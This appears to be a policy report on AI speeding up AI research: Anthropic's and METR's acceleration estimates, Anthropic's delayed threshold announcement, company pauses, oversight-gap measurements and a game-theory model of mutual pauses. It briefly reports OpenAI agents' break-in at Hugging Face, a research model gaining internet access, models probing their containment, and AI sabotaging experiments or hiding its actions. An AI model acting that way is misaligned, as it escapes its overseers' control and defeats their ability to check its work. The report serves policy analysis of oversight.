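According to Anthropic, AI systems did 26% of its research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. If that 26% had taken no time and the rest had gone on as before, the company would have moved only about 35% faster. The rise is more informative than the level, because it suggests that the share of work still needing close human direction could shrink quickly. But these figures measure automation and can't show whether discoveries are getting harder to make.

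Anthropic's other figures measure output and come with large caveats. By the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, which the company says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa, a researcher at METR, reasons that if engineers had spent half their time on work other than coding, and more code had required proportionally more of that work, speeding up coding alone could at most have doubled their output. An eightfold rise therefore suggests either that AI sped up the other work too, or that much of the new code is worth less than the old. One reader who replied to Kwa recognised the second explanation, saying that people can test more ideas when code is easier to produce, but find good ones about as often as before.

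The fourfold estimate comes from a poll of 130 employees. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report, and judged that such surveys provide little evidence because of their small samples, their wording and people's poor record at estimating how much AI helps them.

Even if staff productivity could be measured reliably, its effect on progress would still be disputed. Anthropic thought staff productivity would have to rise about 40-fold, roughly ten times the gain it observed, before overall progress doubled. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the necessary gain at about fivefold.

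OpenAI's report of September 2026 mostly describes how much AI the company uses. By mid-August its median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on AI agents, according to Fortune (2026), or about $150,000 over a working year. The company also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Companies don't usually spend as much as a salary on a tool that doesn't work, so the spending figures are some evidence that the agents are valuable. But they don't measure results, and agents can run for three days and produce nothing. Mink, who covered the report for the newsletter The Rundown AI, notes that the size of OpenAI's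 advantage remains difficult to measure.

The best evidence of acceleration is that Anthropic's rate of improvement nearly doubled, which METR attributed mostly to AI itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* drew on internal data, but its estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where AI can most easily check its own work. The speed-up is an instance of the feedback loop in which AI accelerates AI development. It fits Redwood Research's conversion better than Anthropic's, unless Anthropic's staff have become enormously more productive since March. The estimate doesn't show whether the acceleration will last.

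Estimates like this also depend on when the analyst assumes the old trend ended. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) reports Anthropic's calculations from the spring. Progress had become 1.86 times as fast if the trend changed with the release of Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it changed one model later, with Opus 4.6. The higher figure is mostly due to a single exceptional model.

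The pace of progress can also double without self-improvement. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, long before AI did much AI research. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. A single new method can apparently double the pace, and the pace can then stay at the new level for years.

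METR's time horizon, a popular measure of progress, can also be misleading. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time, and it has been doubling every three or four months. Ord points out that it behaves like the average time between a machine's failures, which becomes infinite when the machine stops failing. A model with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in the test, but it might still be unable to learn a new job.

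People therefore read the same evidence in opposite ways. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a July 2025 expert workshop, describes some observers who see signs of full automation and others who see a mundane extension of existing software tools. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American in response to Anthropic's figures, "Maybe things will speed up; maybe it won't." METR has since found an acceleration at at least one company, but how long it will last is still unknown.

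### Current forecasts

Most forecasts are about when AI will be able to do the research rather than what would happen next. In a METR pilot study in August 2025, AI experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave 8%. Both groups answered before the acceleration at Anthropic that METR later measured, so they would probably give higher figures today.

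Jack Clark of Anthropic told Axios in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) that progress would speed up in the coming years. He had already estimated a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help. Anthropic sells the technology, which is a reason for caution about his forecasts, but it also has data that outsiders lack.

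In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden expect that, after full automation, the loop will make software between a million and ten million billion times as efficient before it reaches its limits. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this gain equals 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate.

| Who | When | Forecast |
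|---|---|---|
| AI experts in METR's pilot study | August 2025 | 20% chance that growth in effective compute triples by 2029 |
| Superforecasters in the same study | August 2025 | 8% chance of the same |
| Davidson and Houlden | 2025 | 6 to 16 years' worth of progress between full automation and the limits of software |
| Jack Clark | May 2026 | 60% chance of AI that can build its own successor by the end of 2028 |
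| Kokotajlo and his co-authors | July 2026 | Superintelligence around 2030 if governments make no deal |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | An automated AI researcher by March 2028 |

The dates for automation cluster around 2028, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the people who gave them follow the same trends and often talk to one another. OpenAI's date is also a target, which the company might miss. Clark's forecast could come true without an intelligence explosion, since a system could build a successor that was only slightly better and take as long to build it as people do now.

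On present evidence, a further acceleration of perhaps two or three times looks likely, because AI is still taking over more of the work. A tenfold acceleration lasting more than a few months is possible, but it requires r to stay above 1 with little new compute. The best estimates that account for compute put r below 1 about as often as above it.

### What each speed would leave time for

California's quarterly risk summaries, and the almost two years that its frontier-AI law took, won't shrink when AI speeds up. The amount of AI progress that fits into such periods depends on the pace:

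| Pace compared with today | Time for a year's worth of progress | Progress between two quarterly reports | Progress while a two-year law takes shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1 year | 3 months' worth | 2 years' worth |
| Twice as fast | 6 months | 6 months' worth | 4 years' worth |
| Ten times | About 5 weeks | 2.5 years' worth | 20 years' worth |
| Thirty times | 12 days | 7.5 years' worth | 60 years' worth |

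If r is below 1 and progress gradually slows, legislatures can make most of the rules through their usual process. They would see several generations of models before they had to settle the hardest questions, and they would have time to correct laws that failed.

If capabilities rose at two or three times today's pace, a law drafted for current models would be out of date by the time it took effect, unless it let officials adjust the thresholds. But there would still be time to develop the inspection equipment for Plan A, which Alexander thinks would take one or two years, and to negotiate with China in the meantime. Safety researchers would have months with each new model instead of weeks.

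The rates of progress in the last two rows of the table could not last long. If software has 6 to 16 years of progress left at today's pace, a tenfold pace would use that up in 7 to 19 months. A new law would come too late, so officials could use only the powers, tests and equipment they already had. A 60-day wait between models would hold back as much progress as now takes more than a year and a half.

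The early warning signs would also be mild. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, the pace of progress takes nine and a half months after full automation to double. It reaches five times today's level about 15 months after full automation and ten times after 17. A government that waited for a fivefold acceleration before acting would have about two months before the pace doubled again.

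## Whether a plan would be triggered in time and kept

The early signs of a fast transition may be mild, so a plan needs somebody to recognise them in time and then take action that means giving up money or a lead over competitors. The record from 2026 is not encouraging on either count. Anthropic had a written threshold, its own internal data and an outside evaluator, yet its announcement that it had met the threshold came perhaps four months late. OpenAI stopped training its best models, but only for 11 days and because of a security failure.

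### Signs that the loop has begun

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measurements of how far AI has taken over AI research and whether people can still supervise it. Five come from experiments, two from staff surveys, three from records of daily work and four from the way a company is organised. These six bear most directly on timing:

| Measurement | Possible sign of onset | What could mislead |
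|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to reach a fixed test score | It falls faster than before | The gain may come from better data or larger training runs |
| How researchers spend their time | They write less code and spend more time directing and checking AI | The company may have changed its priorities |
| What the company's chips are doing | More of them run AI systems for the company's own use | Companies would first need a way to classify the uses |
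| Compute as a share of research spending | It rises | Chips may have become more expensive |
| Number of researchers | It falls | Demand for researchers may rise until AI can do the whole job |
| AI's part in big decisions, such as launching a training run | Staff adopt its recommendations with little change | Staff may understate how much they rely on it |

The number of researchers is the easiest of these for outsiders to track, but it could be badly misleading. AI makes researchers more productive before it replaces them, so a government watching for layoffs might see companies hiring until shortly before full automation.

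Chan and colleagues would worry most about combinations of measurements, and don't think any single one is enough. For example, if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work, that would suggest a growing "oversight gap", the difference between the supervision the research needs and the supervision it gets. A plan could reasonably use this gap as a trigger alongside the pace of research. A company is safer if its research pace has doubled but its staff still catch nearly every error than if the pace has risen by half and nobody reads the code.

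Companies already have much of the data, including what they need to work out how many researchers they employ and how much they spend on compute. They would need new systems for other measurements, such as logging each time an AI tries to sabotage an experiment or hide what it did. Outsiders could start by estimating headcount and compute use from public sources, but they can't see most of the other data.

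Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures in confidence, perhaps as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets, but they could hide a single company's acceleration, which a government would most want to catch. Officials would therefore need to see each company's figures, even if the public saw only the totals.

Scores on capability tests, the most familiar indicator, are becoming less useful. By early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of all Anthropic's own hacking tests, so those tests could not show any further improvement. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

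### What outsiders missed

Anyone who looked only at released models could have missed this year's acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models are consistent with a single jump when Anthropic built Claude Mythos and an unchanged pace otherwise. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that explanation. METR could place those models on the timeline because Anthropic told it when most employees had started using each one.

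People who study the subject full-time were surprised too. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 15% to 30% this year, and Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Legislators, who have less time and data, would probably make less accurate predictions.

METR learned more because Anthropic gave it access to internal information. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR's evaluators saw test scores for unreleased models and internal training data from 12 August to 29 October, and interviewed researchers. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance.

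The work took 85 days from first access to publication, about six times as long as the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted between models. An evaluator who started from scratch each time would still be reviewing material when the company moved to its next model. Evaluators who stay inside a company should be quicker, and Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with some.

Anthropic allowed METR to publish its main judgements about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

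He has a point, since evidence that might persuade governments to slow the race could speed it up if it were made public. But this is a reason to show the evidence to a regulator in private, which no regulator has required. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agrees that legislators should ask for the full report.

### How Anthropic met its own threshold

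Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how the company will manage the risks of stronger models, sets a threshold for automated research. A model would meet it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company could also meet it without such a model if progress became twice as fast as it would have been without much help from AI.

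*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out several conditions for the second route. The new pace must be double both the fastest pace Anthropic sustained before AI contributed significantly and the pace it would otherwise expect. Automation must plausibly explain a substantial part of the change, so extra staff or chips alone would not count. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

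Each condition is open to dispute. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up, while METR's evaluators subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view.

The company's earlier reports show how such uncertainty can delay a warning. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

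Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, included an updated version of the threshold. The public text put the acceleration below a factor of two. Anthropic was less sure in the private text, where its central estimate was just under two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

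METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR considered the public version an understatement. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by then.

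What happened next came out in documents for investors, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public:

- On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- On 2 November it added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and not on what it had observed from current ones.

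Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages. Securities law penalises companies that mislead investors about important risks, which may be why the public could first read it in the prospectus.

If Anthropic did cross the threshold by 15 July, it announced this 118 days after that date. At twice the old pace, 118 days brings as much progress as nearly eight months did before. Four days before the company gave its verdict, Cotra (2026) concluded from the published results, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but not on this assessment.

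The dispute shows that a threshold needs a **burden of proof** as well as a number. METR's main estimate was that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. A rule that required action once the best estimate reached two would not have applied, and neither would a rule that required confidence that progress had doubled. A rule that required action unless the company could rule out a doubling would have applied. All three rules have the same threshold, so a company could adopt any of them and tell the public that it acts at a factor of two.

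Acting on expectations is sensible, because test results describe research already done. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and its redactions covered METR's material on the forecasts. The company could fix this by giving its forecasts in advance to an evaluator, who could later report whether they were accurate without publishing the details.

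Meeting the threshold did not stop any work. The steps Anthropic plans under its policy are useful, but none of them slows the research. It plans to record all critical development activity, use AI to watch for dangerous behaviour by staff and other AI systems, do more security research, test its models' alignment systematically and publish further risk reports.

### What it took to make a company stop

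Anthropic's first scaling policy, in 2023, committed it to pausing training if its models' abilities outgrew its safety measures. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the stricter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also concludes from the company's prospectus that it will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if others do.

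Anthropic has still delayed its next pretraining run, and Amodei writes that it has given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead many times. So the company can choose to stop, but it no longer promises to. Rivals deciding whether to slow down need to know in advance what other companies will do, and they can predict that better from a promise than from a good record of voluntary decisions.

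OpenAI paused twice in 2026, both times after security problems. The first pause came the month after its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, which *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes. OpenAI explained the second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November.

| Pause | Trigger | Length | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, some reinforcement learning, announced 18 August | Security concerns after the July break-in | Two weeks | OpenAI said it would rewrite its safety rules |
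| OpenAI, training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | 20 September to 1 October | Frontier training has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order |
| Anthropic, pretraining of its next model | The company decided to require higher standards of alignment and security | At least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic is using the time to improve alignment and protect the model's weights |

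After the September pause, OpenAI also began to require a written safety case (an argument from evidence that a model is safe enough) and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. Its strongest models continually test the barriers meant to contain them. These are substantial changes for 11 days, and the pause shows that a frontier developer can stop its most important work at short notice and survive.

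A company loses less from a pause if it can move the affected computing power to other models, as OpenAI mostly did in August. A government that ordered a pause would have to say whether companies may do this, because otherwise halting one model could speed up work on the next-best one.

Both of OpenAI's pauses followed a fault that its staff could identify and repair, so the company knew when it could resume. An intelligence explosion might begin without any fault, while experiments were succeeding and customers were pleased with the new models, and nobody could identify a repair that would make it safe to continue. So although the pauses are good evidence that OpenAI will stop after an incident, they are weak evidence that it would stop because its research was going unusually well.

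The American government has come closer to acting on a model's abilities alone. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that the government told Anthropic to restrict access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because of their hacking skills, and later asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while officials assessed it. Both companies complied, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Officials can evidently act quickly on a specific danger that they know how to test for, but these restrictions applied to outside users, not to the companies' own research.

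Both companies have also made more general statements in favor of slowing down. OpenAI says in its principles that it expects periods of work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* reports that Anthropic's research arm wants the world to keep the option of slowing or pausing. Neither statement specifies an event that would start a slowdown or pause.

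### Grades for planning

The Future of Life Institute asks independent experts to grade AI companies on safety, from A to F. One of the six categories is existential safety, which covers whether a company has a credible plan for preventing AI from causing human extinction or permanently escaping human control. In 2025 no company scored above a D in this category. One reviewer wrote that none of them had "anything like a coherent, actionable plan".

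Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026) reports that seven experts graded nine companies for the newest edition, published in July 2026. Anthropic came first in five of the six subjects. The industry again failed on existential safety, as AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) also reports. According to Krishan, the experts also found that companies were reversing earlier red lines, including bans on military use.

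In 2025 a Google DeepMind spokesperson told *The Guardian* that the index did not take account of all the company's safety work. The reviewers depend largely on public documents and on what companies choose to tell them, so a company with a good private plan could get a bad grade. The institute that publishes the index wants superintelligence banned, so it may be hard to impress with any plan for building superintelligence.

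The first objection is weaker for existential safety than for the other subjects. Secrecy may be harmless when a company is fixing a flaw in its own product, but a plan for the transition has to influence what rivals and governments do, and they can't respond to a plan they haven't seen. But a better grade wouldn't prove much, because a company could earn it with a well-written document and later withdraw its promises. Anthropic still led the ranking five months after it dropped its commitment to pause, partly because the index compares it with companies that had promised less.

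### Where the plans agree

The published plans can be compared on the four things that a usable plan needs:

| Plan | Trigger | Actor | Action | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's current policy | Progress doubles, or the company expects it to, largely because of AI | Anthropic | More monitoring, security work and reporting | Outside reviewers, subject to redactions |
| White House accord | None defined | Six companies | Monitor models and fix problems | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee |
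| OpenAI's capability limits | Loss and other measurements reach an agreed level | Every frontier developer | Go no further until monitoring meets a milestone | Not specified |
| Amodei's speed limit | A company finishes a significantly more capable model | Companies, under a new law | Wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models | Evaluators inside companies, and a government agency |
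| Plan A | A deal between governments, then AI as good as top experts | The United States and China | Slow down, then pause for several years | Inspection of chips and data centres |
| MIRI's draft treaty | A training run above a fixed amount of computation | The United States, China and other members | Ban the run | Inspection of chips, and interviews with researchers |
| Statement on Superintelligence | None; the ban would start at once | Not specified | Ban development until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Not specified |

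Five of the seven proposals involve someone outside the company checking what it does. This is the broadest agreement among people who disagree about most other things. A government could start with outside checks without choosing between a slowdown and a halt. Evaluators with permanent access would be useful under Amodei's law, and Plan A would need people with the same skills.

The triggers have much less in common. By December 2026 the leading companies had long since passed MIRI's ceiling on computation. Anthropic had met its own threshold, but OpenAI had not reached the range of loss where Pachocki expects the next surprises. A minister who asked whether it was time to act would get different answers depending on the trigger. Reporting all three measurements for every company would take little effort and would at least show how they relate to one another.

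The plans also differ in what ends a restriction. Amodei's waiting period normally expires on its own, so the company only has to wait. OpenAI's proposal and the Statement on Superintelligence each set a condition, and somebody has to judge whether it has been met. A timed restriction is easier to accept because everyone knows when it will end, but it may end before the problem is solved.

Most of the stronger plans also depend on China. Amodei welcomes the White House's steps to set up an incident-reporting hotline with the Chinese government. A hotline could help prevent a misunderstanding after an accident, but it doesn't let either side check whether the other is keeping a promise.

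### Why neither developer wants to pause alone

A simple example shows why companies keep making their promises conditional on one another. Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to pause or race. The payoffs are invented and cover everything a developer cares about, including profit, influence and safety.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
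| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and nothing by pausing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So they both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if they both paused. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose the developers agree to pause, and inspectors always catch a developer that breaks the agreement and impose a penalty of F. A developer that cheats while the other pauses gets 4 − F, compared with 3 for keeping the agreement, so any penalty above 1 makes the mutual pause stable.

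Inspectors won't catch every breach. If they catch one with probability d, a cheater loses d × F on average, and the pause is stable only if

F > 1 ÷ d

| Chance of catching a breach | Penalty must be more than |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 10% | 10 |

Larger penalties can make up for weak inspection only up to a point. If the most anyone can take from a cheater is the 4 it gained, inspectors have to catch more than a quarter of all breaches. Better inspection is often more realistic than a bigger fine, which is why several of the plans emphasize it.

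False alarms raise the required penalty further. If inspectors wrongly punish an honest developer with probability e, the penalty must exceed 1 ÷ (d − e). With a 50% chance of catching a cheat and a 10% chance of a false alarm, the minimum penalty rises from 2 to 2.5. An ambiguous trigger such as "significantly greater capabilities" would produce more of these errors than a limit on computation, so vague wording makes an agreement harder to keep even if everyone means well.

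Existing penalties, such as California's fines for breaking its reporting rules, are probably far smaller than the example requires. A company that abandons a voluntary promise mainly risks its reputation.

Developers could also punish cheating by ending the pause. Suppose they choose repeatedly between pausing and racing, and that if one cheats, both race from then on. A cheater gets 4 once and then 1 in every later round, while two developers that keep the agreement get 3 each in every round. With these numbers, the threat is enough to deter cheating if the chance of another round is always at least one in three.

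The threat of punishment fails if a developer can win the whole contest by cheating, because there would be no later round in which to punish it. A developer close to superintelligence might believe it was in that position. The threat also fails if detection is too slow. A fine four months after the breach may be enough while progress is gradual, but if progress were ten times faster than today, the cheater would by then have gained what would take more than three years at today's pace.

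How tempting it is to break a mutual pause depends on what the developers believe. The payoff of 4 for racing alone is based on the assumption that the racer would benefit from what it built. If its leaders thought they would probably lose control of the system, they might value winning alone at only 2, and would then have no reason to break the pause, with or without a fine. They would still race if they expected the other developer to, because racing would get them 1 and pausing alone would get them 0. Each would therefore need convincing evidence that the other had stopped.
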